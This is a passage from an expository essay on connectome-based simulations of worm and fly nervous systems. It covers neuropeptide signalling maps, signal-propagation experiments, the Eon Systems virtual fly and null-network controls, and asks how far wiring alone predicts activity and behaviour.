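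Shiu's team had found earlier that hunger affects feeding mainly by acting on the sugar-sensing neurons and a few of the neurons they contact. A modeller could therefore imitate hunger by stimulating the sugar-sensing neurons more strongly, and the simulated fly might then extend its proboscis to weaker sugar, as a hungry fly would. But the modeller would have changed only the input, not the state of the simulated brain.

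## Neuropeptides and the mapped network of the worm

Bentley and colleagues list only 18 of the worm's 302 neurons as sources of the four monoamines, but nearly every neuron makes neuropeptides, and most make many kinds. Biologists have used genetic and biochemical data to map which neurons could signal to each other with peptides. They inferred each connection from gene activity, and nobody has observed most of them carrying a signal.

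### From gene to signal

A neuropeptide starts as part of a longer, inactive protein called a precursor. Enzymes cut the precursor into shorter chains, some of which act as signals. One precursor often yields several peptides. *Microinjection of Synthetic Peptides Into Caenorhabditis elegans* reports that the worm has 160 peptide genes and more than 300 peptides.

A neuron packs its peptides into dense-core vesicles, which have dark centers under an electron microscope. It fills these vesicles in the cell body and then moves them along its axon, whereas it can refill ordinary synaptic vesicles at the synapse. It can release the peptides at a synapse or elsewhere on its surface, so a peptide signal does not need a synapse at either end.

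After release, peptides diffuse through the fluid between cells, as monoamines do. The time this takes rises with the square of the distance, so spreading ten times as far takes about a hundred times as long.

Most peptide receptors, like most monoamine receptors, are G-protein-coupled, so peptides tend to change how a neuron responds to its other inputs, over seconds or longer. *Neuropeptides encoded by nlp-49 modulate locomotion, arousal and egg-laying behaviours* points to growing evidence that peptides give some connections in a circuit more influence than others. In the notation used for monoamines, they change $m(t)$, the factor that multiplies a synapse's weight.

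### Matching peptides to receptors

A peptide affects only cells that have a receptor it can activate, so the first step in mapping peptide signals is to find which peptides activate which receptors. In *System-wide mapping of peptide-GPCR interactions in C. elegans*, Beets, Zels and colleagues (2023) tested more than 55,000 combinations of worm peptides and receptors. The peptide activated the receptor in 461 of them, less than 1 percent.

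*Global analysis of neuropeptide receptor conservation across phylum Nematoda* describes how this kind of test works. Researchers make hamster ovary cells produce one worm receptor together with Gα16, a G protein that works with many different receptors, and then add a peptide. If the peptide activates the receptor, Gα16 makes the cell release stored calcium, which causes a calcium-sensitive protein to give off light.

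Using the same G protein every time makes it practical to test many receptors. But receptors that excite worm neurons and receptors that inhibit them both make the hamster cell light up, so a modeller can't tell from the test which kind a receptor is.

The tests also show how much peptide each receptor needs. The usual measure is the EC50, the concentration that produces half of the maximum response. In the simplest model, a receptor's response at concentration $C$, as a fraction of its maximum, is

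$$\text{response}=\frac{C}{C+\text{EC}_{50}}$$

At a peptide concentration of 50 nanomolar (nM), a receptor with an EC50 of 5 nM gives 91 percent of its maximum response, while one with an EC50 of 500 nM gives 9 percent.

Ripoll-Sánchez and colleagues, who built the peptide map, set the limit at 500 nM because experiments in living worms had confirmed pairs in this range. They also grouped peptides from the same gene. This left 92 pairs, each with one peptide gene and one receptor gene, and gave 51 receptors at least one known partner. The limit is a judgement call, and a pair at 5 nM counts the same on the map as one at 500 nM. The team repeated some analyses with a limit of 100 nM and found a similar overall structure.

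To find out which neurons make each peptide and receptor, the team used CeNGEN, a database of RNA measurements from single worm neurons. A trace of RNA may be noise, so they had to decide how much was enough to count a gene as active. They checked several thresholds against worms engineered to glow in the cells where a particular gene is active, for 17 peptide genes and 9 receptor genes. The strictest threshold matched best. It probably misses some neurons, but it excludes many false links.

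For each couple, the rule for drawing a link from neuron $i$ to neuron $j$ is then

$$A_{ij}=P_i\,R_j\,D_{ij}$$

where $P_i$ is 1 if neuron $i$ makes the peptide's RNA, $R_j$ is 1 if neuron $j$ makes the receptor's RNA, and $D_{ij}$ is 1 if the two neurons are close enough. Otherwise each is 0. This is how Bentley and colleagues linked neurons by monoamines, with a limit on distance added.

### How far peptides travel

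The result depends heavily on what "close enough" means. Ripoll-Sánchez and colleagues considered four answers:

- Long range: a peptide can travel between any two neurons in the worm.
- Mid range: both neurons need fibres in the same part of the body (head, midbody or tail).
- Short range: both need fibres in the same bundle. The team distinguished 27 bundles.
- Contact: within the nerve ring, the worm's largest bundle, both also need fibres in the same one of its four layers.

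The team had no direct measurements of peptide spread, so they tested these models by looking for receptors that would be useless under each one. They used 23 peptide-receptor pairs in which the peptide activates only that receptor and the receptor responds only to that peptide. If peptides never left their layer, a neuron with one of these receptors should always touch a neuron that makes the matching peptide. But 21 of the 23 receptors occur in at least one neuron that has no such contact. For example, only the ASG neurons in the worm's head make the peptide CAPA-1, and their axons lie in the fourth layer, but the receptor for CAPA-1 occurs in all four layers.

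Some receptors seem to need peptides from further away. Thirteen of the 23 occur in neurons of the pharynx, the worm's throat, and for seven of these the matching peptide comes only from outside the pharynx. The team therefore discarded the contact model. They focused on the mid-range model, the strictest that fits all the peptide-receptor couples, and on the short-range model, which fits everything except the pharynx and a pair of neurons called CAN.

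This reasoning assumes that neurons don't make receptors they never use, and that the tests had found every peptide that activates each receptor. If a neighboring neuron released an activating peptide that the tests had missed, the receptor would appear to rely on a more distant source. The evidence against the contact model is stronger than the evidence for the mid-range model, because calcium imaging also indicates that peptides cross between layers of the nerve ring.

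### Thirty thousand possible links

The worm's 302 neurons form $302\times301=90,902$ ordered pairs, counting A to B and B to A separately. A network's density is the fraction of these pairs that have a link, so multiplying the densities that Ripoll-Sánchez and colleagues report by 90,902 gives the approximate number of links in each network.

| Network | Density | Links |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical synapses | 0.025 | 2,300 |
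| Monoamines | 0.024 | 2,100 |
| Peptides, short range | 0.34 | 31,200 |
| Peptides, mid range | 0.44 | 40,300 |

In *First map of wireless communication in the nervous system*, the MRC Laboratory of Molecular Biology, which led the work, gives a total of 31,478 peptide connections, close to the short-range figure.

On these numbers, even the short-range network has nearly 14 times as many links as the synaptic one. The team used an older version of the worm's connectome. Later versions list more connections, so they would give a smaller ratio, though still a large one.

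The two networks overlap on 1,522 pairs of neurons, which is only 5 percent of the short-range peptide links but about two thirds of the synaptic ones. Nearly 30,000 of the short-range peptide links run between neurons with no synapse in that direction, so a connectome-only model has no connection to adjust. Where the model does have a connection, the sending neuron can usually also release a peptide that the receiving neuron has a receptor for, so the connection's weight may not stay fixed.

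The overlap is larger than chance would produce. If the short-range links were spread evenly over all pairs, about 34 percent of the wired pairs, or roughly 780, would have one. Part of the excess probably comes from anatomy, since the short-range model requires two neurons to have fibres in the same bundle, and neurons with a synapse between them do. Neurons with many synapses also tend to have many peptide links. The overlap is therefore weak evidence that peptides evolved to modify particular synapses.

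About 35 percent of the linked neuron pairs in the short-range network depend on a single combination of peptide and receptor genes. At the other extreme, AVD, a pair of neurons that helps control movement, and PQR, an oxygen-sensing neuron, share 18 combinations. A modeller can't add these up to get a connection strength, because several combinations may share a receptor, different receptors could have opposing effects on the receiving neuron, and the sending neuron may release its peptides at different times.

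Individual peptide-receptor couples also form very different networks. Ripoll-Sánchez and colleagues call 23 of the 92 networks broadcasting, because few neurons make the peptide and more than 50 have the receptor. Another eight are integrative, with many senders and few receivers. Most of the rest are local, with few senders and few receivers. A model that gave every peptide the broadcasting pattern of monoamines would therefore misrepresent most of them.

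### A core of 156 neurons

Ripoll-Sánchez and colleagues also looked for a rich club, a group of well-connected neurons with more links to each other than expected from their total number of links. They compared the real network with 100 shuffled versions in which every neuron kept its number of links. The synaptic network has a rich club of 11 neurons, which help the worm move forwards and backwards. The rich club of the short-range peptide network has 156 neurons, more than half of the nervous system. About 68 percent of the possible links within this group exist, twice the density of the whole network.

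The map contains no signal strengths or speeds, so it can't show that evolution has optimised the peptide network for efficient communication, as the team infers from this structure. It does show that peptide signalling is much less centralised than the wiring. Only ten neurons have more than 50 links in the synaptic network, whereas more than half have over 200 in the short-range peptide network.

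All 11 neurons in the synaptic rich club are among the 25 best-connected neurons in the peptide network. But six other neurons, none of which stands out in the wiring diagram, have more peptide links than any of these 11: the pairs AVK and PVQ, and the single neurons PVT and PVR.

AVK and PVT release no known classical transmitter or monoamine. A modeller who assigned signs by transmitter, as Shiu and colleagues do for the fly, would have no basis for assigning them one. PVQ contains unusually many dense-core vesicles, which also suggests that it specialises in peptides. Earlier experiments link AVK and PVT to sleep and arousal, but biologists know little about what PVQ and PVR do.

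Several of these hubs have very long fibres. Those of PVQ and PVR, for example, run from the tail to the nerve ring, which gives these neurons many partners in the short-range and mid-range models. The same neurons remain central in the long-range network, which has no distance limit, because they also make combinations of peptides and receptors that connect them to many other cells.

### Neurons that the wiring leaves isolated

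The pharynx has 14 classes of neurons that form many synapses with one another, but only one pair of neurons, RIP, connects them to the rest of the nervous system by synapses. In the mid-range peptide network, every class of pharyngeal neuron receives at least 90 percent of its incoming links from outside the pharynx. NSM, the neuron whose serotonin makes worms dwell, has more than 100 outgoing peptide links to neurons outside the pharynx.

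The peptide links between the pharynx and the rest of the nervous system exist only if peptides travel far enough. The short-range model treats the pharynx as a separate system whose neurons signal only to each other. The network is dense under both models, so its density is more certain than its links to the pharynx.

The two CAN neurons have no chemical synapses, and Ripoll-Sánchez and colleagues describe them as virtually unconnected by gap junctions too. Deleting CAN from a model of the worm's synapses would therefore have no effect on any other neuron. Yet CAN and the pharyngeal neuron M4 are the only neurons whose destruction kills the worm. In the peptide network, CAN has many incoming and outgoing links.

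The peptide map also includes links from a neuron to itself. About 58 percent of the worm's neurons make both a peptide and a receptor for it, so they could respond to their own signals. The oxygen sensors URX and PQR are among the neurons with the most different peptide-receptor pairs of this kind. The team suggests that self-signalling might keep these neurons' activity steady, which would suit cells that signal the oxygen level continuously. But feedback steadies a neuron only if it opposes the neuron's activity. If the receptor instead made the neuron more active, the link could prolong or amplify a response.

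Some of these links may connect neighbouring cells. The motor neurons that drive forward crawling, for example, have many peptides and receptors in common, as do those that drive backward crawling. A peptide released by one neuron could help coordinate the cells next to it.

Peptides could also act in chains. Ripoll-Sánchez and colleagues found 121 combinations of a peptide gene and a receptor gene that occur in the same neurons more often than expected by chance. The peptide activates the receptor in only 5 percent of these combinations. In the others, the receptor might control the release of the peptide, which would pass the signal on to further neurons. If so, one peptide could affect neurons that have no receptor for it.

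### What a link leaves open

A link from neuron A to neuron B in the map means that A contains RNA for a peptide, that B contains RNA for a receptor which the peptide activates in a hamster cell, and that the two neurons are within the assumed range. It does not show that A ever releases the peptide, or that enough of it reaches B. The map also lacks the signs, release rates and timing that a simulation needs.

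A peptide's family doesn't reliably indicate whether it excites or suppresses nervous system activity. *Caenorhabditis elegans in neuroscience* reports that FLP peptides, one of the worm's three main peptide families, usually suppress this activity in behavioural tests but can also excite it.

How long a neuron releases a peptide can matter as much as the sign of the peptide's effect. Touch-sensing neurons release FLP-20 peptides when something touches the worm, making it briefly more responsive. The same neurons can also release FLP-20 over a long period, which causes lasting changes in the worm's smell circuits. The links on the map would be the same in both cases.

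The map is incomplete as well. The worm has about 150 genes for known or suspected peptide receptors, and Ripoll-Sánchez and colleagues could place only 51 of them. The tests did not cover insulin-like peptides, which seem to act mainly through a different kind of receptor, DAF-2. The map also omits cells outside the nervous system, which also send and receive peptides. The team therefore expects the true network to be even denser. That is plausible, but some of the existing links may be false, because RNA doesn't guarantee a working protein and neurons may process the same precursor differently.

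Testing a link by deleting the peptide's gene often fails, for reasons that *Microinjection of Synthetic Peptides Into Caenorhabditis elegans* explains. A gene may encode several peptides, so a change in behaviour doesn't show which one was responsible. Several peptides may also activate the same receptor, so deleting one gene may have no visible effect. The paper instead describes injecting a single peptide into the worm and then looking for receptor mutations that abolish the response.

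Another approach is to disable many genes at once. *Dissecting the genetic landscape of GPCR signaling through phenotypic profiling* describes two collections of mutant worms that together disrupt 1,654 genes for G-protein-coupled receptors and 152 neuropeptide genes. The researchers used them to identify a neuropeptide that interacts with three receptors to control how worms move when oxygen is low. Experiments like this can test possible links between neuropeptides and receptors, but only for one behaviour at a time.

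### The map in other worms

Researchers have since filled some of the gaps in the list of peptide-receptor pairs. *DeorphaNN*, which presents a method that uses computed protein structures to predict which peptides activate a receptor, describes two receptors that had not responded to any peptide in the original tests. Later experiments matched one of them, NPR-34, to the peptide SNET-1-1, which the method ranks first out of 364 candidates. For the other, SEB-2, the synthetic version of a likely partner had lacked a chemical bridge, which may explain the negative result. A missing link on the 2023 map is therefore poor evidence that two neurons don't signal to each other.

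*Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans* combines the same receptor tests and RNA data to propose which peptides carry signals that seem to bypass synapses. *CeDNe*, a software framework for modelling the worm's nervous system, includes the peptide and receptor maps.

*Divergence in neuronal signaling pathways despite conserved neuronal identity among Caenorhabditis species* (Toker, Ripoll-Sánchez and colleagues, 2025) compared *C. elegans* with two related worms. The three species last shared an ancestor more than 45 million years ago, but they have the same types of neurons. The team mapped peptide signaling in all three using 84 peptide-receptor pairs. Between 70 and 84 percent of the links in one species were also present in the other two, and the hubs were largely the same.

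The molecules behind these links usually differed between species. Only about 1.2 percent of the shared links used the same set of neuropeptide-receptor pairs in all three species, and 36 percent had no pair in common. In *C. elegans*, for example, few neurons make the receptor NPR-1, which affects whether worms feed alone or in clumps. The receptor is much more widespread in the other two species, so the neuropeptide that binds it, FLP-21, can reach many more neurons.

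Dense networks partly overlap by chance, but links placed at random at this density would match in all three species only about a fifth of the time. Toker and colleagues conclude that the overall structure of peptide signalling remains stable while its molecules change. Evolution may instead preserve something simpler, such as the number of peptide and receptor genes each type of neuron uses. A neuron with 20 peptide genes will have links to many others, whichever 20 they are.

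Knowing that a link exists in two species isn't enough to simulate it in both, because it may have a different effect if it uses different receptors in each species.

### Towards a peptide map of the fly

No comparable map seems to exist for the whole fly brain. *Select Neuropeptides and their G-Protein Coupled Receptors* reports that biologists have matched most known families of fly neuropeptides to receptors. The harder task is to work out which of the roughly 139,000 neurons in the connectome make each peptide and receptor.

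Fly researchers have mapped parts of the system instead:

- *Cell type-specific driver lines targeting the Drosophila central complex* surveys the activity of genes for 41 neuropeptides and 18 of their receptors in the adult central brain.
- *Synaptic connectome of the Drosophila circadian clock* predicts peptide links among the neurons that keep the fly's daily rhythm. Most groups of these neurons make at least two of the relevant receptors, and one makes at least seven.
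- Wang and Lehmann (2026), in *Neuropeptide F-expressing neurons in Drosophila constitute centrifugal pathway to optic lobes*, located about 50 neurons that make neuropeptide F, a peptide involved in feeding, sleep and stress.

The most detailed of these efforts, *Synaptic connectome of a neurosecretory network in the Drosophila brain* (McKim, Gera and colleagues, 2026), identified 80 cells in the female brain map that release peptide hormones into the fly's circulation. These cells receive signals about taste, smell and the gut, but they make few synapses onto other neurons, and one small group makes most of those. In a connectome-only model, most of these cells would therefore receive input but have almost no effect on other neurons.

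McKim and colleagues used RNA data to infer which of these cells could signal to each other with peptides and which body tissues could respond to them. As with the worm map, these are possible links. The hormones of 24 of the 80 cells are still unknown.

Electron microscope images may help identify some peptides. McKim's team needed to work out which of two groups of six cells, similar in shape and position, made the peptide myosuppressin and which made another called DH44. They compared the shade of the cells' dense-core vesicles with that of vesicles in a neuron already known to make myosuppressin. In two of the three fly connectomes they examined, one group's vesicles matched the known neuron's, and the other group's were measurably different. This supported the team's earlier identification, which was based on the cells' inputs. It is much less clear whether vesicle shade can distinguish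 dozens of peptides across a whole brain, especially as one neuron may contain several.

Even with every peptide identified, modellers couldn't simply apply the worm's connection density to the fly. The fly's brain is far larger than the worm's nerve ring, so distance probably rules out peptide signalling between a greater share of neuron pairs. *First wireless map of worm's nervous system revealed*, an announcement from the British research funder UKRI, says the worm team is working with others on peptide maps of fish, octopuses, mice and humans, where the same problem will arise.

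## How well wiring predicts activity and behaviour

A peptide map lists possible links between neurons. To find out which neurons affect each other, researchers have to stimulate one and see which others respond. They can also use the results to test the wiring diagram, because a model built from it should predict those responses.

A connectome-only model can match a real animal in its behaviour, its neural activity or the mechanism behind them. If a simulated fly grooms its antennae when dust lands on them, as a real fly does, its behaviour matches. If the same neurons fire in both, its activity matches too. Its mechanism matches only if the grooming has the same causes, in which case silencing a neuron should have the same effect in both. Each kind of match needs its own evidence, because a model can reproduce behaviour without the right activity, or activity without the right mechanism.

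### Stimulating one neuron at a time

In *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans*, Randi, Sharma and colleagues measured how signals spread through the worm's head. They bred worms whose neurons respond to light and glow more brightly when calcium rises inside them, a sign of activity. A laser stimulated a single neuron for up to half a second while a microscope recorded the others. They repeated this every 30 seconds, for up to 40 minutes per worm, in 113 worms that were awake but held still.

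This produced data on 23,433 pairs of neurons, counting each direction separately, or 66 percent of the possible pairs in the head. In 1,310 pairs, about 6 percent, the second neuron responded reliably enough for the team to call the pair functionally connected. The team used a separate test to identify pairs with no functional connection, and many pairs passed neither test, so the other 94 percent are not all known to be unconnected.

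A functional connection can be indirect, with the signal passing through other neurons. About 11 percent of the functional connections were inhibitory. This is probably an underestimate, since inhibition is visible only in a neuron that is already active.

Before the team immobilised them, the worms crawled at about 0.02 mm per second, compared with 0.15 for ordinary worms, so their signalling may differ too.

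### Comparing the responses with the map

Neurons with a direct connection on the wiring map were more likely to be functionally connected than neurons several steps apart, but a large fraction of the directly wired pairs showed no functional connection. This is less surprising given that Randi and colleagues counted two neurons as wired if even one of four mapped worms had a single contact between them.

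For a fairer comparison, the team simulated the whole network, so that the prediction for each pair included every route between the two neurons. They took connection strengths from synapse counts, signs from gene activity, and other values from earlier models. Pairs with a large predicted response did tend to respond more strongly. Over all pairs, however, the agreement was poor. The team reported it as $R^2$, usually defined as

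$$R^2=1-\frac{\sum_k (y_k-m\,x_k)^2}{\sum_k (y_k-\bar y)^2}$$

where $x_k$ is the voltage change the simulation predicts for pair $k$, $y_k$ is the measured change in brightness, $m$ is the slope of the best-fitting line, and $\bar y$ is the average measured response. A perfect prediction scores 1. The simulation scored below 0, which means that guessing the average response for every pair would have given smaller errors.

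The team then fitted the strengths and signs of the mapped connections to the measurements, without adding any other connections. The fit improved but was still poor. This is stronger evidence against the wiring diagram than the first result, because it suggests wrong weights are only part of the problem. It isn't conclusive, because the fitting relied on simplifying assumptions and the model's neurons may have behaved unrealistically in other ways.

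A model can mistake an excitatory connection for an inhibitory one, as with the connection from AFD, a temperature-sensing neuron, to AIY. AFD releases glutamate, and AIY has receptors through which glutamate can inhibit it, but AFD excites AIY because it also releases peptides.

### Signals outside the wiring

To test for signals that bypass synapses, Randi and colleagues repeated the experiment in 18 mutant worms without UNC-31, a protein that helps dense-core vesicles release their contents. These worms should release far less peptide and monoamine. They had a smaller proportion of functional connections than normal worms, and their responses matched the wiring diagram somewhat better, but still poorly.

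The clearest case is RID, a neuron with only a few weak outgoing synapses. Stimulating it activated three types of sensory neuron (URX, ADL and AWB) that the simulation predicted would not respond. The responses were weaker or absent in the mutants. All three types have receptors for peptides that RID makes. The shortest wired routes from RID to these neurons take two or three steps and rely on single contacts that appear in only one of the four mapped worms.

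The team also found 53 pairs of neurons that had a functional connection in normal worms but not in the mutants. Signals between these pairs travelled about as fast as those of other functional connections, some in under a second. If peptides carry these signals, then peptides can activate a neuron directly, much as a synapse does, as well as adjust how it responds to other inputs.

Most of the 53 pairs have a matching peptide and receptor. This is only weak evidence that peptides carry their signals, because about a third of all neuron pairs have a match in the short-range peptide map, and more do if peptides travel further. In one of the 53 pairs, the signal runs from M3L, a neuron in the worm's throat, to URYVL, a sensory neuron outside it. If a peptide carries that signal, peptides can leave the throat, which is an assumption of the mid-range map.

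### What else the mutation changes

This argument assumes that losing UNC-31 leaves ordinary synapses intact. Wang, Chow and colleagues tested this assumption at the synapses between motor neurons and muscles (*The exocytosis regulator complexin controls spontaneous synaptic vesicle release*, 2025). They activated the neurons with light and recorded the current in the muscle. In worms without UNC-31, the peak current was smaller than normal by a factor of 2.15 at excitatory synapses and 1.36 at inhibitory synapses.

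Missing peptides don't seem to explain the loss. Worms without EGL-3, an enzyme needed to process most neuropeptides, had normal currents. Removing EGL-3 from worms that already lacked UNC-31 had no further effect, and restoring UNC-31 only in the excitatory motor neurons brought back their signals. Wang and colleagues conclude that UNC-31 helps ordinary synapses release transmitter. They argue that some connections missing from the mutants' atlas may be indirect synaptic routes that became too weak to detect.

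If each excitatory synapse along such a route passes on $1/2.15\approx 47$ percent of the usual signal, and the effects multiply, a two-step route passes on 22 percent and a three-step route 10 percent. A response that was modest in a normal worm could easily disappear.

The objection is strong against the list of 53 pairs, which depends on comparing normal worms with mutants. It is weaker against RID, because the wired routes from RID are so poor that a model of the wiring predicts no response even in normal worms. The objection also doesn't explain why normal worms match the map poorly. The recordings come from synapses onto muscle, so the loss at synapses in the head could be larger or smaller. A cleaner experiment would block particular peptides or receptors and leave UNC-31 intact.

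### Predicting undisturbed activity

Randi and colleagues also tested how well the map predicts which neurons are active together when nobody stimulates them. Synapse counts alone predicted this poorly, and the simulation of the whole network did better but still fairly poorly. Predictions improved markedly when the team used the measured responses to simulate the effects of driving six well-chosen neurons. This simulation used a curve, called a kernel, fitted for each functionally connected pair. The kernel converts the activity of the stimulated neuron into the activity of the one that responds.

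The recordings came from different worms, which counts in the method's favour. But the team had to use imaging light seven times as bright as in the main experiment to see enough activity, so some of the supposedly spontaneous activity may have been a response to the light.

The kernels don't specify how a signal travels. A kernel from neuron A to neuron B looks the same whether the signal crosses one synapse, passes through five neurons or diffuses as a peptide. The method that best predicted the worm's activity therefore doesn't identify the mechanism behind it.

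*Diverging Network Architecture of the C. elegans Connectome and Signaling Network* (2025) compares the worm's wiring diagram with the signaling atlas. Groups of neurons that signal strongly among themselves mostly don't match the groups in the wiring diagram, except in the throat, whose neurons form a separate group in both. Only the AVE pair, which helps the worm crawl backwards, belongs to the core of well-connected neurons in both networks. Having many synapses is therefore a poor guide to how widely a neuron's signals spread, although the atlas lacks data on a third of neuron pairs and its strict threshold may hide weaker connections.

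### The Eon fly

No comparable atlas exists for the fly brain, so much of the public argument about fly models has been about behaviour. In March 2026 the company Eon Systems released a video of a simulated fly that walks towards food, stops to clean dust off itself, walks on and eats. Its chief executive appeared to confirm online that the company had uploaded a fruit fly. The company's *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) gives a much more modest account.

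The program uses the brain model built by Shiu and colleagues, and Shiu worked on the project. When the simulated body touches sugar or collects dust, the program activates the matching sensory neurons. It runs the brain model for 15 ms, reads the activity of a few output neurons, moves the body for 15 ms, and repeats. Two types of neuron, DNa01 and DNa02, control steering, and a third, oDN1, sets the forward speed. Another group of neurons starts grooming, and the motor neuron MN9 starts feeding. A real fly has more than 1,000 neurons that carry commands from the brain to the body.

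Controllers adapted from NeuroMechFly, an existing body model, move the legs; the brain model does not. Other researchers had trained these controllers to imitate walking flies. Eon's engineers set by hand how much a given neuron changes the turning speed. The company compares its approach to predicting a car's path from its steering wheel, accelerator and brake without simulating the engine.

The fly also has a visual system, based on the model of Lappalainen and colleagues, but Eon Systems calls its activity somewhat "decorative" because it hardly influences behaviour. According to Carboncopies Foundation's *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded*, this visual model produced the glowing neurons shown beside the fly in the video. Viewers were therefore watching neural activity that had little effect on what the fly did.

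Eon acknowledges the known limits of Shiu's brain model, such as its lack of internal state. It adds that the 15 ms cycle may be too slow for some behaviours and that the body can't yet flee from a looming object. Eon also warns that the demonstration doesn't prove that structure alone can reproduce everything a fly does.

### How much did the brain model contribute?

Carboncopies, which promotes research on brain emulation, argues that the body hides the brain model's mistakes. A body that can already balance, walk and groom can turn a noisy or badly timed command into a normal-looking step. Output from a random generator, or from a model of another animal's brain, could also look like fly behaviour. The simulated world may be so simple that only one action makes sense at each moment.

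This argument holds for the walking and grooming movements, but it is less convincing for the choice between actions, because random commands would not reliably make the fly groom when dusty and eat when it reaches sugar. The brain model does link the right senses to the right actions. But Shiu's team had already shown this for feeding and grooming without a body, and a few hand-written rules could probably do the same in such a simple world.

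An adviser who helped found Eon has defended the demonstration as a partial upload, in which the brain steers the body much as a player steers a video game character. The adviser argues that such a crude model might have produced nothing fly-like, so its success is weak evidence that much of the necessary detail can be inferred from the wiring. That is a fair point about feeding and grooming, but the video adds little to the evidence for it, which comes from Shiu's experiments on living flies.

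The Carboncopies Foundation proposes instead judging a model by whether its neurons fire in the same patterns as the animal's, regardless of how well it performs the task. For a fly, the tests include whether the model has the same internal compass and switches between states in the same way. A model claimed to be a copy of one particular fly should also have that fly's memories. The Eon fly has not passed any of these tests.

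### A worm's brain in a fly's body

Brunton, Abe and colleagues (2026), in *The digital sphinx*, illustrated the problem by attaching a model of the worm's 302 neurons to a simulated fly. They randomly connected 148 sensors in the fly's body to the worm's 82 sensory neurons. They trained an artificial neural network, the decoder, to turn the activity of the worm's motor neurons into forces at the fly's leg joints. They rewarded the decoder for copying the movements of real walking flies and left the worm's connections unchanged.

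A model that used a worm's connectome to control a fly's body walked very much like a fly, even though worms have no legs and have fewer neurons in total than a fly has motor neurons for its legs. Brunton and colleagues conclude that the model is meaningless as biology, and that realistic behaviour is not evidence of a realistic brain when a trained decoder connects the two.

The journal *eLife* published the work with its reviews in August 2026. In its assessment, the journal called the study valuable and the evidence for the basic claim solid, but asked for more analysis and a better description of the methods. The main gap is a missing control. Brunton's team says a randomly connected network would have worked equally well, but did not test one. One reviewer asked them to run that test and also to shuffle the worm's connections.

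Without these controls, the experiment shows that the wrong wiring can be good enough, but not that the wiring contributed nothing. Two reviewers pointed out that worms also move rhythmically, so the decoder might be using a real rhythm from the worm's circuits. Brunton's team attributes the rhythm in the model's neurons to feedback from the stepping legs, which makes the reviewers' explanation less likely but doesn't rule it out. It is also unclear whether the same approach would work for a less repetitive task, such as navigating by sight.

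The Eon fly's controllers, by contrast, learned to walk before they were connected to the brain model, and people set the links between the two. The sphinx is therefore a reason for caution about both designs, but it is direct evidence only about models whose decoder was trained while connected to the brain model.

### Shuffling the fly's wiring

Muñoz Arias ran the kind of control that the sphinx lacked, on the female and male maps of the fly's whole nervous system. In his main experiments, a fixed rule rather than a learned one turned the motor neurons' spikes into forces at the joints. He compared the real wiring with null networks, which are versions of the map with some of its information scrambled.

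The most drastic shuffle reassigned each connection to a random target anywhere in the nervous system. A less drastic one swapped targets only within a cell type, so each neuron still contacted the same cell types. Another kept every connection but shuffled the synapse counts among each neuron's outputs. The table gives results for the male map, except for the leg rhythm ranges, which cover both maps.

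| Function | Real wiring | Targets swapped within cell types | Synapse counts shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firing of MN9 with strong sugar input | 51 Hz | 51–54 Hz | 0–4 Hz |
| Movement of a pushed leg joint, relative to motors off | 0.29–0.51 | 0.60–1.01 | 0.60–1.01 |
| Legs whose circuits produce a rhythm, out of six | 4.75 | 0–2.75 | 0.25 at most |

A lower number in the second row means the leg resists the push better. All three functions depend on the synapse counts. The leg's resistance also depends on exactly which neurons within a cell type connect, but the response to sugar doesn't. The rhythm depends mostly on each neuron staying in its own leg's circuit. When the shuffle preserved this, between 1.25 and 5.25 legs produced a rhythm.

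These tests show what the model depends on, which may differ from what a fly depends on. The model sets each connection's strength by its synapse count, so shuffling the counts was bound to affect the results. The leg rhythm also depended on how the neurons were modelled, which the wiring map doesn't specify. With spiking neurons like Shiu's, at most 5 percent of 4,320 runs produced a rhythm. It appeared with the same wiring when Muñoz Arias replaced those neurons with units whose firing rate varies smoothly.

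Chance could also explain some of the preprint's results, because many of its comparisons used only five shuffled networks. If the wiring made no difference, the real network would be equally likely to take any of the six ranks, so it would come out highest or lowest one time in three. Muñoz Arias treats single results of this kind only as indications. The evidence for the leg reflex is stronger, because in the male map it fell outside the range of two sets of ten shuffled networks.

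Other behaviours never appeared. With either map, the simulated fly needed an added controller to stay upright, coordinate its six legs and remain stable in the air. Sugar on the feet never activated MN9, although real flies extend the proboscis in response. The map includes the outputs of all the sugar neurons in the legs, but their routes to MN9 were 20 to 500 times weaker than those from the mouth. The two maps also gave different responses to an approaching disc, which triggered the take-off signal in every run with the male map and in none with the female map, whose left visual system is incomplete.

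### When a shuffled network fails for the wrong reason

Null networks can mislead as well. Minnick and colleagues had reported that a simulated fly with the female wiring could navigate to food by smell, while flies with rewired brains could not. Muñoz Arias rebuilt their simulation. In his version, the fly reached 22.8 of 32 food sources on average, compared with 30.25 in the original, so the copy was not exact, but the pattern was the same. With shuffled wiring the fly reached 6.2, and a fly walking at random reached 1.9.

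The navigation came from a hand-written rule that slowed the legs on the side with the stronger smell. The brain model supplied only one number, valence, which set how strongly the rule applied. Valence was 1.50 with the real wiring and 0.15 with the shuffled wiring. When Muñoz Arias fixed valence at 1, the fly reached 23.5 sources with the real wiring and 22.9 with the shuffled wiring. Removing the neurons that normally produce valence also made little difference, with the fly reaching 24.8 sources.

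Shuffling the brain did ruin the behaviour, so the original comparison was correct in a narrow sense. But it did so by changing one number, and the brain contained no circuit for navigating. A simulated fly that approaches a smell with positive "valence" may likewise rely on a single number and have no navigation circuit.

### What could reveal the inside of the animal

One reviewer of the sphinx model asked how its makers could have known it was meaningless if they had not built it to be. They could not have learned this from watching it walk. Recording from its neurons would have helped only if they had recordings from the animal to compare. The most informative test is the one Shiu's team ran in flies, which checked the predicted effects of silencing or activating a neuron.

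Because of that test, their 91 percent agreement is better evidence about the brain than Eon's more lifelike video. When activating a neuron moves the proboscis in both the model and the fly, the mapped connections probably perform some of the same functions in both. The evidence is stronger if the prediction fails when the wiring is shuffled, and if no trained controller or hand-written rule could have produced the match.

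So far, though, the tests have been brief. Shiu's simulations last one second, and the worm atlas follows each response for 30 seconds. Worms dwell for about eight minutes at a time, and hunger lasts longer. A model could pass all these tests without having any internal state that outlasts the stimulus.

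## Whether the missing parts are the ones affect depends on

Connectome-only models leave out the slow signals that can sustain an internal state. This would remove exactly the machinery that affect depends on, and keep only the machinery for reflexes, only if the wiring contains nothing affective and the missing parts do little besides produce affect. Those two claims need separate evidence, because one could be true and the other false. Both also require a definition of affect that biologists can test in a worm or a fly.

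### Four properties of an affective state

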